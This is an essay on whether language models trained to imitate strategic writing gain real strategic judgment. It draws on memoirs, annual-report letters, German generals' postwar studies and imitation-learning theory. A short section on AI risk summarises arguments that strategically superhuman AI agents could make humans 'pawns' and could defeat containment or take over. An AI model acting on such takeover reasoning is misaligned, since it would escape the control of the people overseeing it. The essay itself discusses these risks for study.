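# Whether Imitating Human Strategic Writing Yields Competent Strategic Judgment

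## Strategic judgment, strategic writing and text prediction

Large language models begin their training by predicting text that people wrote, including generals' memoirs, chief executives' letters to shareholders, politicians' speeches, and much commentary on them. Researchers disagree about whether a model learns some of the skill that went into the decisions these texts describe, or only how people write about decisions, which is a different skill and much easier for readers to recognise.

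### Strategic judgment

Strategic judgment is skill at choosing actions when opponents respond, information is incomplete and results come late. Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, needed it in 1973, when he had to decide whether to attack Israel, whose conventional forces were superior to Egypt's. Most of his advisers thought the idea foolish, but Sadat bet that seizing a small piece of Israeli-occupied territory would open the way to negotiations. A board of directors needs the same skill when it considers buying a competitor, an example from the management article *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. The seller knows more about the company than the buyer does, other rivals may bid, and years may pass before anyone can tell whether the price was right. Winston Churchill made a political decision of this kind in 1940, when he refused to make a deal with Hitler despite very long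 odds.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) similarly describe strategic business decisions as having high stakes, many interacting parts, and delayed, noisy feedback. A Harvard Business Review article (2013) distinguishes decisions that only have to go well from those that have to go better than a rival's.

In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, the political scientist Friedman and the economist Zeckhauser (2024) use poker to explain how to judge strategic competence. A good player loses many hands, so a few hands reveal little, but over thousands of hands the winnings track skill. Successes also have to be weighted by their stakes. A 60 percent chance of 10 dollars pays off three times as often as a 20 percent chance of 100 dollars, but it is worth 6 dollars on average, compared with 20 for the riskier gamble. Competence therefore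 means good results, weighted by what was at stake, over many decisions, regardless of how well the player explains them afterwards.

Foreign policy has no equivalent of poker chips for totalling a leader's successes and failures. There is no agreed way, for example, to weigh Jimmy Carter's failed attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran against his mediation of the Camp David accords. Friedman and Zeckhauser instead measure relative foresight, which is how well a leader anticipated the consequences of a choice compared with other people who had similar information. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, Barack Obama received estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there that averaged 69 percent, but he put it at fifty-fifty. Bin Laden was there, so one of Obama's most celebrated decisions counts slightly against his foresight. The failed 2009 troop surge in Afghanistan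 counts in his favour, because he had doubted it more than his generals did. Either case alone is weak evidence because, as in a single hand of poker, the outcome depends partly on chance.

Results over many decisions remain a better standard than process, with forecasting accuracy as a partial substitute where nobody can add the results up. Texas McCombs, the business school, teaches instead that nobody should judge a decision by its outcome, partly because the outcome may take many years to unfold. This seems right for a single decision, and Friedman and Zeckhauser would agree, since someone who bets half their savings on a coin flip and wins has not shown any skill. But a careful process doesn't guarantee a good decision either, and Sadat was known for relying on gut instinct. If process were the standard, a system that produced excellent descriptions of careful deliberation would pass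 easily, however good or bad its choices were.

Priem and Cycyota (2001) found that researchers had seldom studied the strategic judgments of top managers, so it is hard to say how good the people in the written record were at strategy, or how high a benchmark they set.

### Strategic writing

Strategic writing is text by or about decision-makers that describes, plans, justifies or analyses strategic decisions. Strategists work largely in text. As Csaszar and colleagues point out, they read news and market reports and write plans, memos and speeches, which is one reason language models look suited to the job.

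Strategic writing can fail to convey the writers' judgment, even to readers in the same government. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The Chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30 percent, but told President Kennedy in a report that it had "a fair chance of success". The report's author, Brigadier General David Gray, said they had expected readers to take this as "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable. A model that learned only from the report would learn the phrase but not the estimate behind it.

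### Why the question matters for AI risk

People who worry about dangerous AI have their own reason to ask whether models have strategic judgment. The pseudonymous writer benwr (2025), in *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, proposed watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, meaning AI agents that outdo even the most capable teams of people when it comes to acting strategically in the real world. Among people, benwr writes, the relevant skills tend to belong to world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. They include at least:

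- modelling and predicting the world, especially individual people and groups;
- social skills such as persuasion, delegation and coalition building;
- planning and acquiring resources over years, and changing the plan as the situation changes.

benwr's claim is that AI agents will not threaten humanity's survival before they reach human level at this, and that the threat will probably follow soon after. Such an agent could lack many other abilities, since it could pay or persuade people to supply them. Unless its goals were compatible with human interests, or people could enforce limits on what it was able to do, humans would from then on be "more like pawns than players".

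Ozzie Gooen, who builds decision-analysis tools, objected in the comments that a small agent on a laptop, with little money to spend, would hardly mean that humanity had lost. Gooen also guessed that strategic agents would have only a limited advantage at first, because the humans around them would be using AI too. benwr answered that the definition concerns action in a particular situation, so the agent on the laptop does not qualify, however well it reasons, unless it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. Gooen, still unconvinced, replied that even those groups are not very powerful without a lot of resources. benwr's answer preserves the definition but makes the threshold harder to spot in advance, since it depends on what people give the agent as well as on what the agent can do.

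Weak strategic judgment would offer some protection, though perhaps not much. In *The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist*, Lee (2024) considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most tasks) that is strong in engineering but weak in strategy. Methods for containing an untrustworthy system would be more likely to work on such an AGI. But Lee thinks that if it could engineer self-replicating machines, the strategic ability of a chatbot might be enough for a takeover.

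### How a model learns to predict text

A text predictor is a model that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. The pieces, or tokens, are words or parts of words. During the first stage of training, pretraining, a program shows the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that this token becomes more probable. The quantity that the program tries to make small is the cross-entropy loss:

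$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gave to $x_t$. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) explains the quantity under the sum as surprisal, measured in bits, which is higher when the model gave the actual token a lower probability. The loss is the average surprisal.

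Suppose a model is trained on an order that begins "At dawn the corps will" and continues "attack the ridge", and that it gives the last three words probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. Their surprisals are 3, 1 and 2 bits, so the loss is 2 bits per word. If training raises the probability of "attack" to 1/2, the loss falls to about 1.33. The loss depends on the probabilities the model gave to these words, not on what happened to the corps. Even if the model had originally put most of its probability on "withdraw", and withdrawing would have saved the corps, the surprisal of "attack" would still have been 3 bits and training would still have pushed the model towards it.

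If, across many documents, 70 percent of commanders in situations that look alike on paper wrote "attack" and 30 percent wrote "withdraw", a model's average loss is lowest, about 0.88 bits, when it gives "attack" a probability of 0.7. A model that gave "attack" 0.99 would average about 2 bits, because its loss would be high whenever a commander wrote "withdraw". The ideal predictor therefore reproduces the mix of what good and bad commanders wrote, unless earlier text distinguishes them.

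Real losses vary a good deal with the kind of text. Greene tested Qwen3 models on news articles published a year after the models' release. The smallest model had a loss of 0.80 bits per byte, and the largest had a loss of 0.60. On James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, the largest model's loss was 1.87 bits per byte.

The companies that build models watch this number closely. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence of a predictor trained on a very large body of data. The post also reports OpenAI's log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss. According to a summary by overfeed.news (2026), this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining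 loss* that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But OpenAI measures this loss on its own computer code, and better prediction of code is at most indirect evidence about strategy.

### Imitation and training on results

Pretraining is a form of imitation, which means training a model to match what people wrote or did, with no reward for good results. Those people are the model's demonstrators. Reinforcement learning, or training on results, uses a reward that depends on what follows the model's actions to make those actions more or less likely next time. In a wargame, for example, the model might order a corps to withdraw. If the corps survives and the side wins, training raises the probability of the moves that led to that result, even if no commander ever wrote "withdraw".

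The same contrast appears in the mathematics. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes pretraining as raising the probability of the one token that the data mark as correct at each step. Other tokens become less likely only because the probabilities must add up to one. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can penalise a bad action explicitly. A model trained only by imitation therefore learns to give "withdraw" a low probability where commanders rarely wrote it, which is different from learning that withdrawing was a mistake.

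Today's deployed models have had both kinds of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the second stage, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. None of Kaplan's examples is a contest against an opponent who adapts. When the reward depends on which strategy memo a grader prefers, the model is still getting better at strategic writing, because the reward can't reflect whether the advice works unless somebody tries it.

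Test scores therefore do not measure imitation alone. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate better prediction from other sources of progress in open-weight reasoning models. Ivanov compared models whose underlying predictors were equally good and found that their scores on a general capabilities index still rose over time, at 52 percent of the pace of the best open models (95 percent interval, 35 to 75). Roughly half of the progress came from something other than better prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models, and the index does not measure strategy. Still, when a deployed chatbot plays a wargame well, its skill cannot simply be attributed to the strategic writing it learned from. Testing imitation alone requires a model that has had only the first stage of training.

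### Four questions in one

Whether imitating strategic writing yields strategic judgment is really four questions, and a yes to one of them leaves the others open.

1. Does the text carry the judgment? The Joint Chiefs' 30 percent was missing from the page that Kennedy read, and no amount of training on that page would recover it.
2. Can training extract it? Replying to Lee, the commenter Seth Herd argued that people mostly learn wisdom from the stories of others who succeeded or failed, and that an AI can do this too. Lee granted the point but answered that people pass on the surprising stories and the ones that suit their beliefs, and that it takes some wisdom to learn from them at all. benwr mentions the possibility that a system which hardly interacts with people during training could never become superhuman at strategy within realistic resources, though benwr does not find it plausible.
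3. Can the model exceed its demonstrators? Matching the spread of what they wrote means matching their mistakes, yet Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it.
4. Does being able to explain a strategy mean being able to choose one? Reed (2026), in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, likens current training to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that a text predictor never finds out what its choices lead to.

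Gooen (2025) argues in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that developers can build systems with sound strategic judgment from existing technology, partly because the most trusted human analysts already work mainly from public information. McBride (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *Mean Articulation Machines* that a model tuned to the frequency of its training text will be reliable for some strategic tasks and fundamentally unsuited to others. Lee adds that developers can train only what they can evaluate, and that evaluating a long-term strategy requires waiting years to see the outcome.

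## How leaders explain their decisions afterwards

Much strategic writing, including memoirs, letters to shareholders and many interviews, explains decisions after their outcomes are known. These accounts can differ from the reasoning behind the decision because leaders protect their reputations, make honest mistakes about what motivated them, or remember their reasoning differently once they know the result. These causes are hard to tell apart in the text, but a reader who wants to correct for them has to try, because using a private diary instead may remove one and leave another.

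### Honest mistakes about one's own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment presented as a consumer survey. Interviewers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

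Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this situation ask themselves what would plausibly lead someone to prefer a pair of stockings, such as the knit or the weave, and give that as their reason, instead of recalling how they chose. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by having women read a long application from a candidate for a crisis counsellor job. The researchers varied five details between readers, including whether the candidate was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her and then reported how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how details of that kind would influence a rating.

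The outsiders' guesses closely matched the readers' own reports, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. But the reports were mostly wrong about how the details had affected the readers' ratings. Their correlation with the real effects was −0.31 for how much readers liked the candidate, 0.14 for her sympathy and 0.11 for her flexibility. Readers were accurate only about what had shaped their rating of her intelligence (0.94), and the outsiders, who had read nothing, did just as well there.

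Critics who reanalysed the Bellows data with other statistics found clear evidence that people had some access to their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment tests whether people know the causes of a mental process rather than whether they know the process itself. Nisbett and Wilson concede that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

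Nisbett and Wilson's result probably applies only in part to a general deciding whether to attack. Unlike a shopper, he may deliberate for days, partly on paper, with colleagues who can contradict him later. But Nisbett and Wilson also expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time, and a general may write his memoirs ten years after the decision, whereas their participants answered within minutes.

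### Knowledge of the result

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely than readers who were not told. The difference remained when Fischhoff asked the informed readers to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. When leaders explain a decision afterwards, it makes a gamble that succeeded look like a sound calculation. If Barack Obama had first stated his estimate of the bin Laden raid's chances after it succeeded, he might easily have put them higher than fifty-fifty.

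People can misremember their earlier opinions even when they know their memory will be checked. Nisbett and Wilson recount an experiment by Goethals and Reckman, who collected high school students' opinions on busing children to integrate schools. A week or two later, they put the students in small groups with a well-prepared confederate who argued against the group's view. Most of the students who had favoured busing changed sides. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and reminded them that their answers were on file. On average, those who had turned against busing recalled having opposed it all along. No student reported that the discussion had changed their mind. Similarly, a minister who began to support a policy only after it worked could sincerely remember having backed it from the start.

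People who write about leaders can make a related error. In *The Halo Effect* (2007), the management scholar Phil Rosenzweig argues that observers infer the quality of a company's strategy, culture and leadership from its results. A chief executive they called bold and focused while profits were rising starts to look reckless to them when profits fall.

Nisbett and Wilson showed in a laboratory that people can sincerely reverse cause and effect when they explain their own judgments. They filmed two interviews with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one and cold and rigid in the other, but his looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most viewers of the warm interview found these traits attractive, while most viewers of the cold one found them irritating. Viewers of the cold interview also insisted that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike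 him, when in fact their dislike had made those traits irritating. A business case that credits a firm's success to its culture may also reverse cause and effect, even if nobody lied.

### Letters to shareholders

Every year, managers of listed companies have to explain results they did not fully control. Bettman and Weitz (1983) examined the letters to shareholders in 181 annual reports and found that managers attributed bad results to outside causes more often than they did good results. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated the study on 208 reports that Singapore companies published in 1985 and 1994, and found the same general pattern.

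It is less clear why managers do this. They may want to look good. But they also plan for success, so they naturally credit the plan when it works and look for whatever upset it when it doesn't. On this second explanation, which researchers call informational, the letters are self-serving without being dishonest. Bettman and Weitz's data did not settle which explanation is right, but Tsang's strongly favoured the informational one. Tsang links this result to evidence that East Asians pay more attention to circumstances when they explain events, so it may not hold for American firms.

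Letters from Europe's most highly valued companies suggest more concern for reputation. Their managers gave more self-serving explanations in a crisis, when they could blame the economy. But the economy does cause more of a company's problems in a crisis, so managers who blame it are not necessarily wrong.

In *Corporate attributions as strategic illusions of management control*, Salancik and Meindl (1984) used 18 years of annual reports to compare companies with stable and unstable performance. Managers of the unstable companies claimed responsibility for both good and bad results more than managers of the stable ones did. They seemed reluctant to blame the environment for poor results, and when they did mention it, they also announced executive changes, as if to show that someone was dealing with the problem.

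Salancik and Meindl interpret owning up to a bad year as a way for managers who lacked real control to appear to have it. They also report that companies that did this performed better afterwards. If their interpretation is right, an admission of fault can be as calculated as an excuse, and readers who always trust such admissions will sometimes be fooled.

### The German generals

After the Second World War, hundreds of defeated German officers wrote about their campaigns for the US Army. Historians know unusually well how these accounts were written, because they have wiretaps, memoranda and letters in which the officers discussed what to write.

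In July 1945, Americans put historical questions to two captured generals, Heinz Guderian and Leo Geyr von Schweppenburg, who consulted Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb, the senior officer in the camp. *Holding down the Fort?* (Krug, 2009) draws on the secret recording of their conversation. Leeb told them to emphasise whenever possible that the German officer "has done nothing but his duty in this war". The three also wanted to convince the Americans that Hitler was a madman and had caused the catastrophe alone.

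The project grew quickly. At times it involved more than 600 officers, and by the time it ended in 1961 they had produced more than 2,500 studies. In March 1947 Field Marshal Georg von Küchler circulated guidelines telling one group of writers to write German war history, not American, and so "create a monument for our troops". They were not to incriminate superiors, comrades or subordinates, and they had to hand over even their notes and drafts so that other German officers could check them before the Americans saw anything. Küchler, whom a court convicted of war crimes in 1948, had his own reasons for caution.

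From that year a small Control Group of former General Staff officers ran the work. Its head, Franz Halder, had helped plan several of the campaigns in question as chief of the army's General Staff from 1938 to 1942. He selected colleagues with similar attitudes, had the final say on outlines and authors, and evaluated each finished study before it went to the Americans. Krug calls him a gatekeeper who occasionally stepped in to emphasise some aspects and play down others.

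Some of this was unintentional. The Americans had grouped the officers by campaign and encouraged them to compare memories, so even an honest author would have drifted towards the group's version. In its 1954 guide to the manuscripts, the U.S. Army Historical Division notes that early contributors relied largely on memory because the documents were destroyed or out of reach. It credits most of them with trying to be thorough and objective, and describes checks against known sources as a recent improvement.

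As relations with the Soviet Union worsened, the US Army wanted to know how to fight the Red Army, and its service schools took up the studies. American officers were therefore learning strategy from these texts long before language models did. Captain Frank Mahin, who promoted the studies, told the staff college at Fort Leavenworth in 1949 that they could serve as a "line of departure" for doctrine, for example on how to conduct a large withdrawal.

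Several generals also wrote for the public. The best-known memoirs are Guderian's *Panzer Leader* and Erich von Manstein's *Lost Victories*. According to DiNardo's *The Falsest of Truisms*, such books gave rise to a version of the war in which the army had been apolitical, Hitler was to blame for the military failures, and the SS had committed the crimes. DiNardo also points out that the English edition of *Panzer Leader* contains a paragraph, missing from the German original, in which Guderian credits British theorists with inspiring his ideas on tank warfare.

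Wartime records contradict the memoirs on specific decisions. An article on the military-history site HistoryNet goes through several of them:

- **Dunkirk, May 1940.** German tanks halted outside the port and much of the British army escaped. After the war Guderian and others held Hitler entirely responsible, but Guderian's own war diary indicates that he had requested a halt for "rest and refit".
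- **The pause in Russia, August 1941.** The generals later explained it by an argument in which they had wanted to take Moscow and Hitler had preferred Ukraine. The argument did take place. But the supply system could barely deliver enough fuel and ammunition for the next day's fighting, so an advance deep into Russia was out of the question at that point. Studies and war games in 1940 had indicated that the tank divisions would run into serious supply trouble about two-thirds of the way to Moscow. The planners had assumed that the Red Army would collapse first.
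- **The drive on Moscow, autumn 1941.** Supply experts warned repeatedly that the army could not both keep advancing and prepare for winter. The generals never passed the warnings to Hitler, because they were as eager to go on as he was. Halder remarked in November that it might not snow until mid-January.

Halder, who later supervised the generals' version, had recorded one of the best pieces of evidence against it in his diary. In early August 1941 he wrote that the Germans had underestimated "the Russian colossus". They had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had by then counted 360. DiNardo also cites the historian Sönke Neitzel, who used secret recordings of captured generals in their cells to show that they said the opposite in private of what they wrote in public.

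None of this excuses Hitler's own well-documented blunders, but it does change the lesson for a strategist. The records suggest that planners should find out how far their supplies will reach and should not dismiss an awkward warning by assuming the enemy will collapse. That is more useful than what a reader would learn from the memoirs, which is that political leaders should leave war to the professionals, and perhaps that an earlier drive on Moscow would have won.

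### Politicians in public and in private

We might expect at least as wide a gap between what politicians say in public and what they say in private. Researchers have measured this gap with operational code analysis, which War on the Rocks describes as sorting a leader's statements into hostile ones, such as threats, and cooperative ones, such as promises or appeals. Over many statements, the balance indicates how the leader sees the political world and prefers to act in it.

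In *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Marfleet (2000) compared Kennedy's public statements with then newly available private material and found that he was belligerent in private at the start of the crisis. But Jonathan Renshon's later study of Kennedy, *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs* (2009), supports the view that public speech is a reasonable guide to a leader's general beliefs.

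After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American forces found thousands of recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings and telephone calls. Political scientists compared 58,000 words of this private talk with 330,000 words of his public speeches and interviews from 1977 to 2000. They scored both for hostility, cooperativeness, his belief that he could control events, and the complexity of his thinking. They scored each trait separately for his views of the world as a whole, the United States, Iran and Israel. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, his public and private scores fell on the same side of the average for world leaders.

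So Saddam largely meant what he said about his enemies. His public and private statements differed most clearly in complexity, which the software measures by counting words such as "possibility" against words such as "absolutely". He qualified his claims more in private. In public he also portrayed Iraq's conduct as less aggressive than he did when discussing strategy with his officials, and claimed more influence over Israel's actions than he privately thought he had.

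These exceptions matter a good deal for strategic judgment, a large part of which is weighing one possibility against another. A text predictor could learn from Saddam's speeches whom he regarded as hostile, but the speeches are a poorer guide to how he weighed possibilities. The comparison also covers general attitudes, not whether the reasons Saddam gave for a particular decision were the ones he acted on. Even in the private recordings, he may have been performing for his advisers.

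### What a predictor learns from such accounts

A model that trains on after-the-fact accounts learns how an author with certain interests explains a certain result. If $e$ is the explanation, $a$ the author and their interests, and $o$ the outcome, then training improves the model's estimate of

$$p(e \mid a, o) = \sum_r p(e \mid r, a, o)\, p(r \mid a, o)$$

where $r$ stands for the real reasons behind the decision. The model sees the explanations but not the reasons. If executives in the same position would write the same letter whatever their reasons had been, then $p(e \mid r, a, o)$ is the same for every $r$, and no quantity of letters will reveal anything about $r$. The outsiders in the Bellows experiment show how well someone can do under these conditions. From one-line descriptions they closely predicted what the readers would report, including the readers' mistakes.

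Being able to predict how a rival's chief executive will justify a bad year, or which excuse an ally will accept, is still a real strategic advantage. But it becomes a problem when a user asks the model what to do, because the model has learned to cite considerations that sound like good reasons, as the knit and the weave did to the shoppers.

Leaders' explanations usually carry some information about what caused a result, but it can be weak. Suppose that after a bad year managers blame either the economy or their own strategy, and that the two are equally likely to be the main cause. If managers blame the economy 80 percent of the time when it was the main cause and 60 percent of the time when their strategy was, an explanation that blames the economy raises the probability that it was responsible from 50 percent to only about 57 percent. An explanation that blames their strategy is better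 evidence, because it raises the probability that the strategy was at fault to about 67 percent.

Skilled readers make such adjustments all the time, and a model could in principle learn to make them too. But estimating the 80 and the 60 requires cases in which the true cause is known from evidence other than the letters. The numbers also differ between kinds of authors, and an admission of fault from one of Salancik and Meindl's unstable companies would deserve less weight.

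### How far other records can correct the bias

Optimists about training on such text can reply that models also train on much of the other evidence. Diaries, diplomatic cables, tapes and rivals' accounts are in print, along with the work of historians who have compared them. A model that has read Halder's diary as well as the generals' memoirs could learn that the memoirs are wrong about August 1941 and, more generally, what defeated commanders tend to leave out. The German case shows that this kind of correction is possible, and it would be surprising if a capable model learned none of it.

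How well records made at the time work depends partly on which bias needs correcting. A diary entry from the day of the decision is free of hindsight, because the writer did not yet know the result. A secret recording reduces the pressure to protect a public reputation. But neither does much to correct sincere mistakes about one's own reasons. If someone had taped Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers as they examined the stockings, the shoppers would presumably have talked about the knit. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the effect of position by comparing many choices, not by finding a more candid account. The equivalent in strategy would be a large collection of decisions and their circumstances, from which a model could work out what leaders respond to, regardless of what they say.

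Agreement between accounts is also an unreliable guide, because the witnesses may not be independent. The 2,500 German studies came from men who had pooled their memories and who, for most of the project, answered to Halder, so they were much closer to one witness than to 600 separate ones. DiNardo describes how popular historians with little German then repeated the memoirs' claims in book after book. A text predictor has to learn the generals' version to predict these popular histories and the corrected version to predict the scholarly works. The version a user gets may depend on how the question is worded.

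Correction can also be slow. The generals' claim that the army took no part in war crimes dates from 1945. Historians were publishing research against it by the 1960s, but Krug notes that most of the German public ignored this work until an exhibition in 1995. A model trained on everything in print in 1960 would have had very little evidence against the memoirs. Today's models may be in much the same position on decisions made in the past twenty years, because the memoirs are already out and many of the archives are still closed.

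Revealing records are also more common in some fields and periods than in others. Few Western politicians are known to have taped their meetings since recordings helped to bring down Richard Nixon, and very few of Saddam's tapes date from 2002 and 2003, when he was preparing for the war that ended his rule. Such records are probably scarcer in business than in war or politics, because outsiders have little to check a chief executive's letter against unless a lawsuit brings internal emails into court. A model therefore has to base any correction for the bias in these letters on other cases, and chief executives may not slant their accounts in the same way as field marshals.

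## What the decision-maker knew and did not write down

Some of what goes into a decision is never written down, even when the author is honest and remembers it accurately. A general may act on an intelligence report, a private conversation or a sense of how tired the troops are, and then write an order that mentions none of these. Facts that the demonstrator used in deciding but that are missing from the model's training text are hidden information. The general may also have skill that nobody, including the general, could describe. Missing facts are probably the worse problem for a text predictor, because skill can at least show in what people do.

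### Skill that is hard to put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can't say how. He called this tacit knowledge. In the 1990s, psychologists at Yale and officers at the US Military Academy tried to find out how much of good army leaders' tacit knowledge they could write down.

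*Tacit Knowledge in Military Leadership* (Hedlund, Horvath and colleagues, 1998) gives several reasons why knowledge can stay unspoken. A commander may recognise an opportunity in the layout of a battlefield without being able to say which features revealed it. Some knowledge applies only to one superior's moods, and some has become so automatic that its owner no longer notices it. Knowledge may also be spread across a staff, so that no one person could write it all down.

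The project began with interviews, which Horvath, Forsythe and colleagues (1994) describe in an earlier report with the same title. They asked 81 officers in charge of platoons, companies or battalions to tell a story about an experience that had taught them something about leadership, then pressed them for the lesson. People questioned this way often start with a platitude, such as that a good leader needs to know people, but follow-up questions tend to reveal much more specific rules.

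The researchers wrote each lesson as a rule with an IF, a THEN and a BECAUSE. One battalion commander had noticed that his company commanders, keen to earn top ratings, accepted missions their units could not handle and were reluctant to ask for help. One company commander worked his unit overtime for two weeks on a job that would have taken two days with the battalion's resources. Under the resulting rule, if commanders behave like this, their superior should make them assess their resources before accepting a mission.

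The interviews produced 174 such rules, which took about 200 person-hours to identify and code. Interviews with battalion commanders yielded at least one rule 89 percent of the time, compared with only 60 percent for platoon leaders. Some officers told stories they felt they had learned from, but could not say what they had learned, even with the interviewers' help.

The Yale and Army researchers used a looser definition of tacit knowledge than Polanyi's. They counted knowledge as tacit if it came from experience, guided action and got little support from the Army's formal training. An officer may be able to state a rule of this kind, and may never have written it down only because nobody asked. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train models on strategic writing, since interviews can add to the record, and the 174 rules are now in print. But the interviews could not capture knowledge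 that the officers were unable to put into words.

The next step was to turn the rules into a test. One question describes a battalion commander who takes out his anger on whoever brings him bad news. The officer taking the test rates eight possible responses from 1 to 9, including bringing a solution along with each problem and telling the commander as little as possible. Scores depend on how close these ratings are to the average ratings given by a group of highly successful officers. Hedlund and colleagues gave the test to 562 officers and compared their scores with how effective the people who worked with them thought they were.

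Officers who agreed more with the experts got better ratings, but the relationship was mostly weak. For platoon leaders, the correlation with superiors' overall ratings was 0.14, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation, and there was no significant correlation with peers' ratings. For company commanders, the correlation with peers' overall ratings was 0.19. For battalion commanders, the correlation with superiors' ratings was 0.42, but only 24 of them had such ratings. Time in the job predicted nothing at any level. Among platoon leaders, the test explained another 2 to 4 percent of the variation in superiors' ratings beyond a verbal ability test and a similar test for business managers.

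Even these modest correlations may overstate how well the test works. The Army chose the experts largely on their superiors' evaluations, so it is not surprising, as Hedlund and colleagues acknowledge, that officers who thought like the experts were also rated highly by their own superiors. On some questions, officers who answered more like the experts had lower ratings. The project also deliberately left out tactics, so it shows that researchers can write down some useful knowledge about handling people, but it provides no evidence about deciding when to attack.

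Officers taking the test only had to rate the options, not explain their ratings, so they could use knowledge they were unable to state. A model trained to imitate strong chess players can similarly pick up some of their skill without any explanations, if it is given enough positions and the moves they chose. For this to work in strategy, the record has to include what the decision-maker saw as well as what they did.

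### The ambush

Let $x$ be what the text records about a situation, $h$ the hidden information and $a$ the action. A perfect imitator learns

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_h p(a \mid x, h)\, p(h \mid x)$$

which is the demonstrators' choices averaged over everything they knew and the model does not.

An invented example shows how much harm this omission can do. A general often has to decide whether to attack along a certain road. There is an ambush 30 percent of the time, and only the general knows when. Attacking scores +10 if the road is clear and −40 if there is an ambush, while retreating always scores 0. The general attacks when the road is clear and retreats otherwise, but writes only "attack" or "retreat" in the orders and never mentions the ambush.

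Anyone who attacks without knowing about the ambush can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5. The average results are therefore:

| Who decides | What they do | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The general | Attacks only when the road is clear | +7 |
| A perfect imitator | Attacks 70 percent of the time, at random | −3.5 |
| An imitator that takes the likeliest action | Always attacks | −5 |
| Someone cautious who knows only the odds | Always retreats | 0 |

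The general never made a mistake, and the imitator has already learned all it can from the orders, so a million more orders would not help. The general's choices were right given what the general knew about the ambush, but the imitator lacks that knowledge. Without it, attacking makes sense only if the chance of an ambush is below 20 percent. Setting the temperature near zero can help a model avoid its demonstrators' occasional errors, but here it makes the imitator's decisions worse.

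Asking for a winning order would not help either. Every attack in the record succeeded, so a model prompted to write the kind of order that leads to victory will always write "attack" and average −5. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that choosing actions by assuming a good result can fail in this way, because the assumption introduces false information about the hidden facts.

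A real language model would have read more than these orders, including manuals and histories that describe ambushes, and might well advise caution. But that good advice would come from reasoning about the odds and the payoffs, which the orders can't supply, and the model would have to follow that reasoning even where it conflicted with the orders. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier theoretical work that reached "no-go" results for cases like this, in which something influences the expert's actions but leaves no other trace in what the learner can observe.

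### Causal confusion

Giving a model more of the surrounding record can make it a worse imitator. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a model that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the recordings include the dashboard, they show a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can then predict the driver's actions very well by braking when the light is on. On the road, it does not brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. A model trained with the dashboard masked has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian, and it drives well.

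This is causal confusion, in which a model learns to base its actions on something that accompanies an expert's action, here an effect of it, as if that were the reason for the action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* also reports experiments in which the researchers displayed the player's previous move as a small number on the screen of the video game Pong. A model trained with the number predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than a model trained without it, but scored worse when it played.

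Driving results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from Wang and colleagues also show that comparing models only on prediction can favor the worse driver. A model that could see where the car had just been was better at predicting held-out recordings than one that could not. But in a realistic simulator, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied a lot.

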